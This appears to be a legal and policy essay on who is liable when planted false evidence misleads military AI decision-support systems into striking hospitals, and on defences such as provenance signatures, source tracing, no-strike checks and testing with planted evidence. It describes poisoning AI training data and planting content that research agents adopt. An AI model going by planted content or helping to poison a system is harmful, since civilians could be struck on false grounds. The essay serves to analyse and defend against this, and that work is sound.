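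Criminal liability is harder to establish, because prosecutors must usually prove that a commander accused of attacking a hospital meant to attack a protected place. An honest belief that the hospital was a military headquarters will generally defeat that charge, even if the belief was careless. A state can therefore be responsible for a strike even if no court could convict anyone for it.

The law is less settled on how an AI system's known weaknesses affect the duty to check. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that a force using military AI must allow for what its enemy can foreseeably do to the system, and must keep monitoring the system's reliability. Kwik limits this to manipulation that the force could foresee and identify. A force that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is more at fault than one that took every reasonable precaution but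 missed a skilful enemy's hidden change.

William Boothby, a specialist in targeting law whom Kwik cites, argues that Article 57 requires armies to do everything feasible to keep their systems robust against known types of interference. The CCDCOE considers a similar interpretation possible for missile-control systems but says states have not explicitly accepted it. A separate duty to secure AI systems against false inputs is therefore still a proposal.

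Even without a separate duty, an army's knowledge of a weakness should affect what counts as reasonable checking. The experiments described earlier showed how often research agents adopted planted conclusions. An army that knows those results and still acts on an agent's conclusion without tracing its sources would find it hard to argue that the deception was unforeseeable.

An officer who approved a strike with three minutes to decide and no way to open the sources may have acted reasonably, and the fault may lie instead with the people who approved a system that hides its sources. Kwik notes that commanders may generally trust their own military's review of a weapon, but must watch for signs that an enemy has compromised it.

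### Ruses and perfidy

Ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, are lawful as long as they break no other rule of the law of war. According to *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, this holds in civil wars as well as wars between states.

Perfidy is the main forbidden form of deception. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then shooting the enemy who comes to accept. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* sets out four conditions: the deception must concern a protection under the law of war, it must invite the enemy to trust in that protection, the deceiver must intend to betray that trust, and the enemy must suffer death or injury as a result. Some states and experts also count capture as a sufficient result.

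Making a hospital look like a military site is almost the opposite of perfidy. It persuades the enemy that a protected place has no protection, and the people who die are patients, not soldiers who trusted a sign of protection. CCDCOE similarly finds no perfidy when a state hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the labels of the two armies, so that confused pilots suspend an attack. Its reason is that the law of war does not protect soldiers from fire by their own side.

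Experts also disagree about whether someone can betray the "confidence" of a machine when no human is involved. The disagreement matters less for an AI decision-support system, because a person reads its output.

The deceiver cannot defend false evidence as a ruse if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on misusing the Red Cross name. In another part of Scenario 15, a state takes over a Red Cross app and sends civilians a false message, which CCDCOE thinks arguably violates that ban. A false report about a hospital, published in the name of the Red Cross, could also violate it, even if no strike followed.

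Under the general law of state responsibility, a state can be responsible for another state's wrongful act if it knowingly helps, directs or coerces that state, but deceiving it does not count as any of these. In Scenario 21, CCDCOE finds that misleading another state is not unlawful in itself. Holding the deceiver responsible therefore requires showing that it broke a rule directly.

### Corn's argument about control

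Gary Corn, in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (July 2026), asks who is responsible when AI-generated deception leads an enemy to strike civilians by mistake. Corn was formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. The argument has five steps:

1. Deceiving the enemy is a lawful method of war unless a specific rule forbids it.
2. Some deceptions will foreseeably draw fire onto civilians. An army might hide its troops and make them appear to be somewhere else, where people live.
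3. Someone who takes control of an enemy weapon and deliberately turns it on protected people is responsible for the result.
4. Without such control, a deceiver may still breach more general duties to take precautions if harm to civilians is foreseeable.
5. Corrupting the enemy's decisions is hard to equate with controlling its weapons, and treating them as the same could arguably relieve the enemy of its own duty to take precautions.

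Corn's argument suggests that many deceivers would not be responsible for the attack itself, though Corn does not reach a firm conclusion. The problem predates AI, and Corn gives the example of D-Day, when the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches.

The third and fourth steps draw on Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts. The rule makes a person who seizes control of a weapon system responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. The commentary also covers hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. Kwik starts from the same commentary but would extend responsibility to more deceivers.

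| What the deceiver wants or foresees | Oslo Manual | Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the system to hit a chosen target or type of target | Responsible for the result | The deceiver's own attack |
| Wants the system to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately | Responsible for the result | The deceiver's own attack |
| Foresees that its strikes will become indiscriminate, without wanting this | Probably breaches general duties to spare civilians | The deceiver's own attack, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

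Kwik goes further because even a careful army may be unable to detect that someone has manipulated its AI system. If the deceiver has no duty to take precautions, nobody will be protecting the civilians.

The fifth step combines a claim about control with a claim about what would follow if courts accepted a broader definition. The claim about control is strong, because a hacker who steers a missile decides where it lands, while someone who posts a lie about a hospital depends on an analyst to believe it and a commander to approve the strike. Kwik recognises this difficulty in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). He imagines an army giving villagers toy turtles with a pattern that makes the enemy's automatic guns mistake the toys for rifles, and considers this an attack on the villagers "via" the guns. But false input to a decision-support system only influences an operator, and Kwik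 leaves open how to judge whether the operator's trust was reasonable and whether the deceiver could foresee it. If officers approve recommendations within seconds, their approval is a much weaker barrier in practice, even though it still counts legally as a decision.

More than one party can be responsible for the same strike, so the worry about relieving the attacker is less convincing. Under Article 51 of the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, and Kwik applies this to deception. Corn's concern has some basis in Kwik's framework, under which an army may have only general duties of care, instead of the full duties of an attacker, if the enemy has turned that army's system on civilians. That might make sense for automatic guns that fired without anyone's approval, but it makes much less sense for an air strike, because the commander who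 approved it also launched an attack.

Kwik is helping to draft a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, a project planned to run until 2027, according to a profile on Völkerrechtsblog. The manual could narrow these disagreements among experts, but it would not bind states.

### The duty to spare civilians

Even if planting false evidence is not an attack, Article 57 requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. According to CCDCOE, these operations include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. An army unit that publishes false claims to get a building bombed seems to meet this definition, although the same unit's ordinary propaganda might not.

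Kwik says the duty would forbid a deception that would obviously make an AI weapon open fire in a crowded street. But if the deception is not an attack, the proportionality rule does not apply, so the deceiver would not have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage the way a pilot's commander must.

Samuel White, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that the law of war can handle data poisoning during a war but rarely applies to poisoning before one. White mainly discusses training data, but a government could also plant false reports about a hospital months before an invasion. If it kept promoting them once the fighting began, the later posts would themselves be acts of war.

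White suggests that the Martens Clause might help fill the gap. This old treaty provision keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity in cases that no treaty covers. White accepts that, on the orthodox view, the clause also applies only during armed conflict.

Some military lawyers already anticipate harm to civilians. In another article for the Lieber Institute, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, recommends covertly poisoning enemy training data. He acknowledges that misidentification caused by the poisoning could lead to physical destruction, and advises limiting the effects to clearly military situations. If a government's planners had recorded this risk, the government could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it.

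### Criminal liability for acting through another person

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a hospital that is not a military objective. It also covers people who commit a crime through another person, whether or not that other person is guilty. This rule seems to fit a deception, because the deceiver has criminal intent and the officer who approves the strike does not. Liability for persuading someone to commit a crime fits less well, because the deceived officer may not have committed one.

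The difficulty is again control, because a deceiver cannot give orders to an enemy air force. The court's judges have required a person who acts through others to have control over the crime, and their cases have mainly involved leaders of organisations whose members obeyed them.

Deception can count as control in ordinary criminal law. If someone puts poison in a syringe and an unsuspecting nurse injects a patient with it, the poisoner is the murderer. But the nurse had no reason to test the syringe, whereas targeting staff have a legal duty to check their evidence, so a lawyer defending the person who planted it could argue that the strike was the staff's own decision. No international court appears to have ruled on a case of planted targeting evidence.

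Liability would also depend on the deceiver's intent. The statute covers a person who means to cause a result, so a deceiver who wanted the hospital bombed could be liable even if the plan was unlikely to succeed. A deceiver who did not want the strike and knew only that it might happen would probably not be guilty, because the statute then requires awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

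### A decoy near homes

Suppose an army puts inflatable rocket launchers in a field on its own side of the front, 200 metres from some farmhouses, to protect its real launchers. The enemy's software classifies the decoys as real, and the resulting strike kills a family in one of the houses.

The decoy is an ordinary ruse, and the army did not want the family to die. The army's main duty, under Article 58, is to protect civilians under its control as far as feasible. It probably acted lawfully if it had no safer field and moved the residents away first, but probably broke the law if it chose the field by the houses when an empty valley was available.

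Kwik would treat tricking an AI system into firing at imaginary tanks as the deceiver's own attack if harm to civilians was reasonably foreseeable. But the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and CCDCOE takes this to exclude a party's violence against people or places under its own control. Kwik's test would matter more if the army had used radio signals or false data to place the decoys behind enemy lines.

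The enemy may have made a reasonable mistake about the launchers, but the houses were in plain view. The deception therefore did not excuse the enemy commander from deciding whether the likely deaths were excessive compared with the advantage of destroying what seemed to be real launchers.

### Posts that name a hospital to draw fire

Suppose a foreign air force is fighting the rulers of a town. A rival faction, hostile to both, wants the town's hospital bombed, so it uses fake social-media accounts to claim there is a command post beneath it. The air force believes the claim and attacks the hospital without warning.

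The air force has broken the law even if it reasonably believed the hospital contained a command post. Nobody was firing from the hospital, so the air force would have had to warn it before attacking even if the command post had been real. The air force has probably also breached its duty to verify the target if social-media posts were its only evidence and it had time to look for more.

The faction cannot rely on the rule that permits ruses, because it intended to harm civilians. That violates at least the customary duties to spare them and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Kwik's framework, the posts would be the faction's own attack on the hospital. Corn objects that the faction never controlled the aircraft, and a court might agree. The faction's members would then escape responsibility for the attack, but not for breaching the more general duties. Whether a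 criminal court could convict them of attacking the hospital through the air force would depend on the same question of control.

If the air force had ignored the posts, the faction's legal position would be less clear. Kwik cites expert manuals that count a failed attack as an attack if the attacker directly intended violence. Applying this to a lie that nobody believed would stretch the rule considerably.

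### Evidence against a site under the deceiver's own control

Finally, a government might fabricate evidence of missiles in one of its own schools so that the enemy will bomb it and the government can publicize the deaths. Similarly, in the last incident in Scenario 27, a state hacks an incoming missile and steers it towards a neighbourhood on its own territory. The officer in charge explains that the state can then accuse its enemy of a war crime. Neither side knows that the missile was already heading for the same neighbourhood by mistake.

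CCDCOE concludes that the hacking is not an attack in the legal sense, because the state directed the missile at a place under its own control rather than at its adversary. The most cynical of the three deceptions therefore falls outside the rules on attacks. But the state has clearly violated its residents' right to life under human rights law, which still applies in wartime and covers reasonably foreseeable threats to life as well as deliberate killing.

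The government that fabricated the evidence would probably have violated the right to life too. It could argue that the enemy caused the deaths by deciding to strike, but it deliberately created the danger and wanted a strike. It also had a duty under Article 58 to protect the children from the dangers of military operations.

A state that attacks a school because of fabricated evidence is in a worse legal position than the state in CCDCOE's scenario. In that scenario, a hack redirected the missile and was the legal cause of the harm, so the state that launched the missile might escape responsibility for its poor intelligence. With fabricated evidence, the missile hits the school that the state chose to target, and any failure to verify the target contributes directly to the deaths.

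If an armed group rather than a government controlled the school, the case against the deceiver would be weaker, because lawyers disagree about how far human rights law binds such groups. The simplest charge might then be murder under the country's criminal law, if a court there could try it.

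## Defences and what they cost

Prosecuting a deceiver after a strike would come too late to save the people in the building, so someone has to catch the false claim before the commander approves the strike. INSS, the Israeli institute that published Hershkovitz's primer, notes that data poisoning often costs the adversary little, while detection, verification and restoration cost the defender a lot.

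### Signed records of a picture's origin

A camera or editing program can attach to a picture a signed record of which device made it, when, and what edits followed. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The device computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone adds a rocket launcher to a signed photograph of a hospital yard, either the editing program records the change or the hash no longer matches.

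A signed record helps only while it is attached to the picture. A forger can remove it, and many social-media platforms strip it from uploads. The picture then looks like the many genuine ones that never had a record. A missing record is stronger evidence of forgery where more genuine pictures have one. If no fake has a valid record and 5% of genuine pictures from a town do, a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.95, which barely changes them. If 90% of genuine pictures have one, it multiplies the odds by 0.1. Many people in war zones use phones that cannot sign pictures, so the 5% case is probably closer to current conditions.

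A valid signature does not show that a scene is real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. The signing can fail too. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture from another camera. Signing can also put photographers at risk, because a record of time, place and device could identify them to a hostile government.

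Leica has sold cameras with the feature since 2023, and Google added it to its Pixel phones in 2025. Signatures are more useful where one organisation controls the whole route, for example when an army buys images directly from a satellite company and wants to check that nobody changed them on the way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for the data that AI systems use. INSS calls for these controls when agencies first create datasets and models, not only when they deploy them.

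### Tracing claims and grouping copies

An analyst or a program can trace each report to where the claim first appeared, then count all reports from that origin as one. For the supposed call between Zelenskyy and Belgium's prime minister, this would have reduced 30 publications to one Belgian article.

Grouping copies would not show whether the first report is true. A single planted document was enough to mislead research agents in about half of their reports, so someone still has to ask how the first source could know. Tracing also fails when it leads to a screenshot, a private chat or an AI summary without links. It is safest to mark such a claim "origin unknown" and not count it as independent of the others.

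Grouping can also merge posts that are independent. Ten patients answering the same appeal for information may use similar words to say that their ward is open, and a program might merge their posts into one. If each post has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a working hospital, two independent posts should multiply the odds by 16, but merging them multiplies the odds by only 4.

Fact-checkers trace claims by hand, which takes time and often requires knowing the local language. Public descriptions of Maven do not appear to mention a feature that groups copies of the same claim.

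### Excluding or discounting editable pages

A stricter defence is to keep an intelligence agent away from pages that anyone can write or edit. This protected research agents with little measured harm to their reports, but the questions they were given were about topics such as restaurants and software. According to an article in War on the Rocks, military planners have come to depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations. Without those sources, they would lose much of what residents say about who is in a building.

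Discounting the pages keeps some of that information. In the earlier example, five independent posts each had a likelihood ratio of 4. An analyst could halve each post's weight by using the square root of its ratio, 2, so the five posts would multiply the odds by 32 instead of 1,024. But ten posts at half weight count as much as five at full weight, so someone who can post without limit can overcome any fixed discount. Discounting therefore works only after the copies have been grouped.

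Some of the most useful evidence that a building is a school comes from public maps that users can edit. Where a map keeps its edit history, software could rely on the version from before the fighting and show recent edits separately. This would miss false entries planted long in advance, and the software would be slower to recognise a newly opened clinic.

### Keeping sources and doubts attached

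If a claim passes through five summaries and each has a 90% chance of keeping its caveat, the caveat reaches the commander only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Storing the first source, the date and the doubts as separate fields, which the software copies unchanged at every step, is more reliable than asking a model to rewrite them.

US intelligence agencies already have rules of this kind for written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires reports to cite their sources, and Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the sources' quality and explain uncertainties. Whether such rules work depends on whether readers check the sourcing. Readers seem to have believed the false report about the Chinese ship for a while because it looked like ordinary analysis.

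*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the Pentagon keep logs and readable traces of a model's reasoning. These would help investigators after a bad strike and might help a reviewer before one. But a trace can accurately record sound reasoning from a forged photograph, so it needs to come with a record of the evidence's origin.

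Reading attached sources takes attention. A commander who receives options within seconds will not read forty caveats, and people learn to skip warnings when software adds one to everything. It may be better to display only the doubts that would change the decision, such as "the only evidence of military use is one anonymous post".

### A one-way rule for public material

An armed force could go further and let public material prompt a check or protect a site, but never justify a strike by itself. For the invented hospital, the lawyer would set aside every post, news story and public map, along with every official report based on them, and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports an attack. No armed force appears to have announced such a rule.

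One defence is a rule that public material can prompt a check or stop an attack, but cannot help to authorize one. An argument for this rule is that almost anyone can publish a false post, but few people can put false footage into an army's own drone feed. Five posts about rocket launchers at a hospital could send a drone to look, but could not help to authorize the bombing. This makes a deception less likely to lead to a strike, which gives deceivers less reason to try. Some checks will be unnecessary, but they take hours of work, whereas a strike cannot be undone. The rule also allows public material to be used where it is most useful, since a school's website could still stop an attack based on an old database.

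The rule works only if analysts trace their sources, because an analyst who does not know that an official report came from a post cannot set the report aside. The check can also produce false confirmations. If an adversary posts false claims about 50 civilian sites, and the check wrongly appears to confirm military use at 2% of such sites, the chance of at least one false confirmation is about 64%. Analysts who have read the posts may be quicker to see a weapon in blurred footage, so a second analyst should judge the footage without knowing the claim.

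A rule requiring other evidence to confirm social-media posts would give less weight to some true posts. In 2015 General Hawk Carlisle, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said airmen had found an ISIS headquarters through a fighter's social-media post. Bombs destroyed the building 22 hours later. Carlisle did not say what other evidence the planners had. The rule would have allowed the strike if they had confirmed the building's use by other means, but if the post was their main evidence, they would have had to wait or call off the strike.

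A harder objection is that the enemy could use false civilian evidence to protect its real military sites, for example by labelling a command post as a clinic on a map. How serious this is depends on how much protection the rule gives.

| Role of public material | False claim that a hospital is a command post | False claim that a command post is a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for or against a strike | Can help justify a strike | Can help prevent a strike |
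| Can prompt a check but not justify a strike | Prompts a check | Prompts a check |
| Cannot justify a strike, and blocks one until disproved | Prompts a check | Blocks the strike until disproved |

The last version would reward the enemy for every false clinic. The middle version mostly delays the attacker, because a commander with strong evidence from other sources could still approve the strike after the check. A clinic is also hard to fake when someone checks, because a real one has patients, deliveries and staff that a health ministry or aid group can usually confirm, though in a besieged town they may be out of reach.

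Checks can still take a lot of time. If an enemy labels 200 depots as clinics and each check takes two hours, staff spend 400 hours that real clinics may need. A mobile launcher may also move before a check is finished, though a depot usually won't. An army would probably need an exception for troops under fire, and staff would be tempted to stretch it. The middle version looks worth the time for buildings, but this is less clear for vehicles, which include aid convoys as well as launchers.

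### No-strike lists and automatic map checks

A protected site is safer if the people about to fire know where it is. According to the US military, the gunship in Kunduz took off in a hurry without the no-strike list loaded. The crew then radioed the coordinates of the building they were about to attack to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's, a check that software can do almost instantly.

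Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the global no-strike list. The customer chooses the distance, how often to repeat the search, and the other data sets, which could include a public map. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the list can be out of date and see potential in adding phone locations and recent pictures from social media or aid groups. Another Palantir program, which the Air Force uses, can scan such material for signs of civilians, and a person confirms or rejects each finding. The account comes largely from the company and gives no error rates.

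The search radius matters because the area searched grows with the square of the radius. If a city has four protected sites per square kilometre, spread at random, a search within 100 metres of a target finds 0.13 sites on average, while one within 500 metres finds about three. Staff who get about three alerts for every target may stop reading them.

A map check, like the no-strike list itself, helps mainly with forgotten or mislabelled sites, not with false claims about known hospitals. If the map is editable, a new entry for a clinic should prompt a check, but deleting an old one should not remove the clinic's protection.

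David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that such tools are very useful but do not suit every war. Planners fighting ISIS in 2015 had told him that approval could take more than 45 days, partly because some targets required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. A war with China might involve thousands of targets a day. His example of such a target is a Chinese commander in a deeply buried headquarters with no civilians nearby. But an automatic search would clear that target almost at once. Checks in cities take the most work because people have to investigate the alerts.

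### Humanitarian notification and its failures

Aid organisations often give armed forces the coordinates of their buildings and the routes of their convoys, directly or through the UN. Military staff then add these to no-strike lists or warn nearby units. The law protects a hospital whether or not anyone has sent its coordinates, but notification makes it harder for an attacker to claim ignorance.

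On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated their movements with the Israeli military. After an inquiry, the military said that its forces had wrongly believed the cars carried Hamas gunmen, and that the convoy's details had not reached the people who carried out the strike.

In Syria, the UN shared the locations of hospitals and other sites with Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition, but attacks on listed sites continued. In 2020 a UN board of inquiry found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of the attacks it examined, and Russia left the arrangement that June. The New York Times had found that some coordinates submitted by aid groups were wrong. Some medical workers feared that attackers could use the list to find targets.

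Notification can help protect hospitals if the force wants to avoid hitting them and the message reaches whoever is about to fire, but it may do harm if the force wants to hit them. It can also correct a false claim about who is in a convoy if the recipient can phone the aid group quickly. The UN or the army also needs to check who sends each notification, since an enemy could register a military depot as a food-aid warehouse.

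### Painted and digital emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are the best-known signs of protection in war, and image-recognition software can learn to find them on roofs and vehicles. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed weapons with just enough AI to recognise these signs and hold fire. This seems a modest and useful safeguard, because the software would only stop attacks.

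Marking civilian sites and vehicles fails when the camera cannot see the sign. World Central Kitchen's cars had the charity's logo, which is not a protective emblem, on their roofs, but the Israeli military said the drone's camera could not make out the logo at night. Smoke or damage can also hide a red cross. Some hospitals leave the emblem off because they fear it attracts fire, and they keep their legal protection without it. An enemy can also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. This is illegal, and if it happens often, soldiers will begin to distrust the sign on real ambulances.

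In 2020 the Red Cross began to develop a digital emblem for computers, networks and data. One design, which researchers at ETH Zurich worked on, uses signed digital certificates. A military hacker could use them to verify that a server belonged to a hospital without revealing that an attack was planned. An international Red Cross conference encouraged the work in 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group the next year.

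The digital emblem might be especially useful in a commercial data centre, where a hospital's servers can stand next to an army's. It would mark the servers, not the building, so it would not by itself stop a missile. It would also let hostile hackers identify which computers belong to a hospital. Targeting software could in principle also read signed records of hospitals' locations, but that would require agreement on who may issue them.

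### Testing with planted evidence

Before deploying an intelligence agent, an armed force could test it and its analysts on a closed network, using cases that contain false reports of military use, true reports, or no such claim. The testers would count the hospitals the system wrongly called military and the military sites it missed, and time each review.

Such a test needs many cases. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for its true error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without an error. If each trial takes an analyst half an hour, that is 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, for one type of false claim. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes ten times as long. A new model may behave differently, so the whole test has to be repeated for it.

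The Pentagon's schedule leaves little time for this. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release and relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks. In a 2024 comparison, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. That comparison did not involve planted evidence, and no newer public figure shows whether the gap has closed.

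Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to test each new version of an AI system for invented facts and prompt injection, and to measure how closely operators check its output at wartime speed. The tests should also cover content poisoning, which needs no hidden instructions. INSS recommends exercises closer to this problem, which test how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable.

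IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the Pentagon pays for tools that detect fake media while neglecting the harder problem of poisoned models. A false written report about a hospital could get past both fake-image detectors and tests for poisoned models. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that reliability and past performance are not enough to judge AI systems, and that evaluators should ask whether a system fits the environment it works in. From a test on honest data, a commander would learn little about how a system would perform in a town where someone is planting false information.

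### US and allied policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover AI decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say officials have neglected these systems because a person still approves the strike. Posts from nearby civilians about unusual military movements are among the inputs in the memo's example of how such a system might build a target list. It makes four recommendations:

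1. Extend the directive to decision-support systems. Name one accountable person for each engagement, have people review every AI-generated target at each stage, keep logs, and require legal reviews of the systems.
2. Pay for more testing, for protection against manipulation, and for simulated "military ranges" where testers can put systems under stress.
3. Set purchasing standards that require systems to resist manipulation and show their reasoning.
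4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how the systems fail.

The second and third are the most relevant to planted evidence, since the memo counts misleading inputs during operations as a form of manipulation. Reviewing a target at every stage is less promising if each reviewer sees the same summary. The memo does not propose a one-way rule or a duty to trace public claims to their origin.

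Congress has authorized some of the testing. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the deadlines for all three had passed by August 2026 and none of them existed. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance as one of its four pillars but assigned it no office or funding. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reports that senators are trying to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, but that important gaps in protecting civilians remain.

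Staff cuts make the existing rules harder to apply. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began building clearer testing procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff. The administration also sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains forces to reduce civilian harm, but a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that closing it would require Congress to change the law. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had lost most of their staff before the Minab strike.

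Allied governments have made broader commitments, though none deals specifically with planted public evidence. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration, which dozens of states have endorsed, that covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and calls for testing throughout their use. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive in 2024 that makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so its members share an interest in how well the American system handles false material.

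These policies do not bind other users of the technology. Bresnick and Probasco say that Russia and China are adopting decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The safety of a hospital near one of those bases would depend on whatever checks Iran applies.
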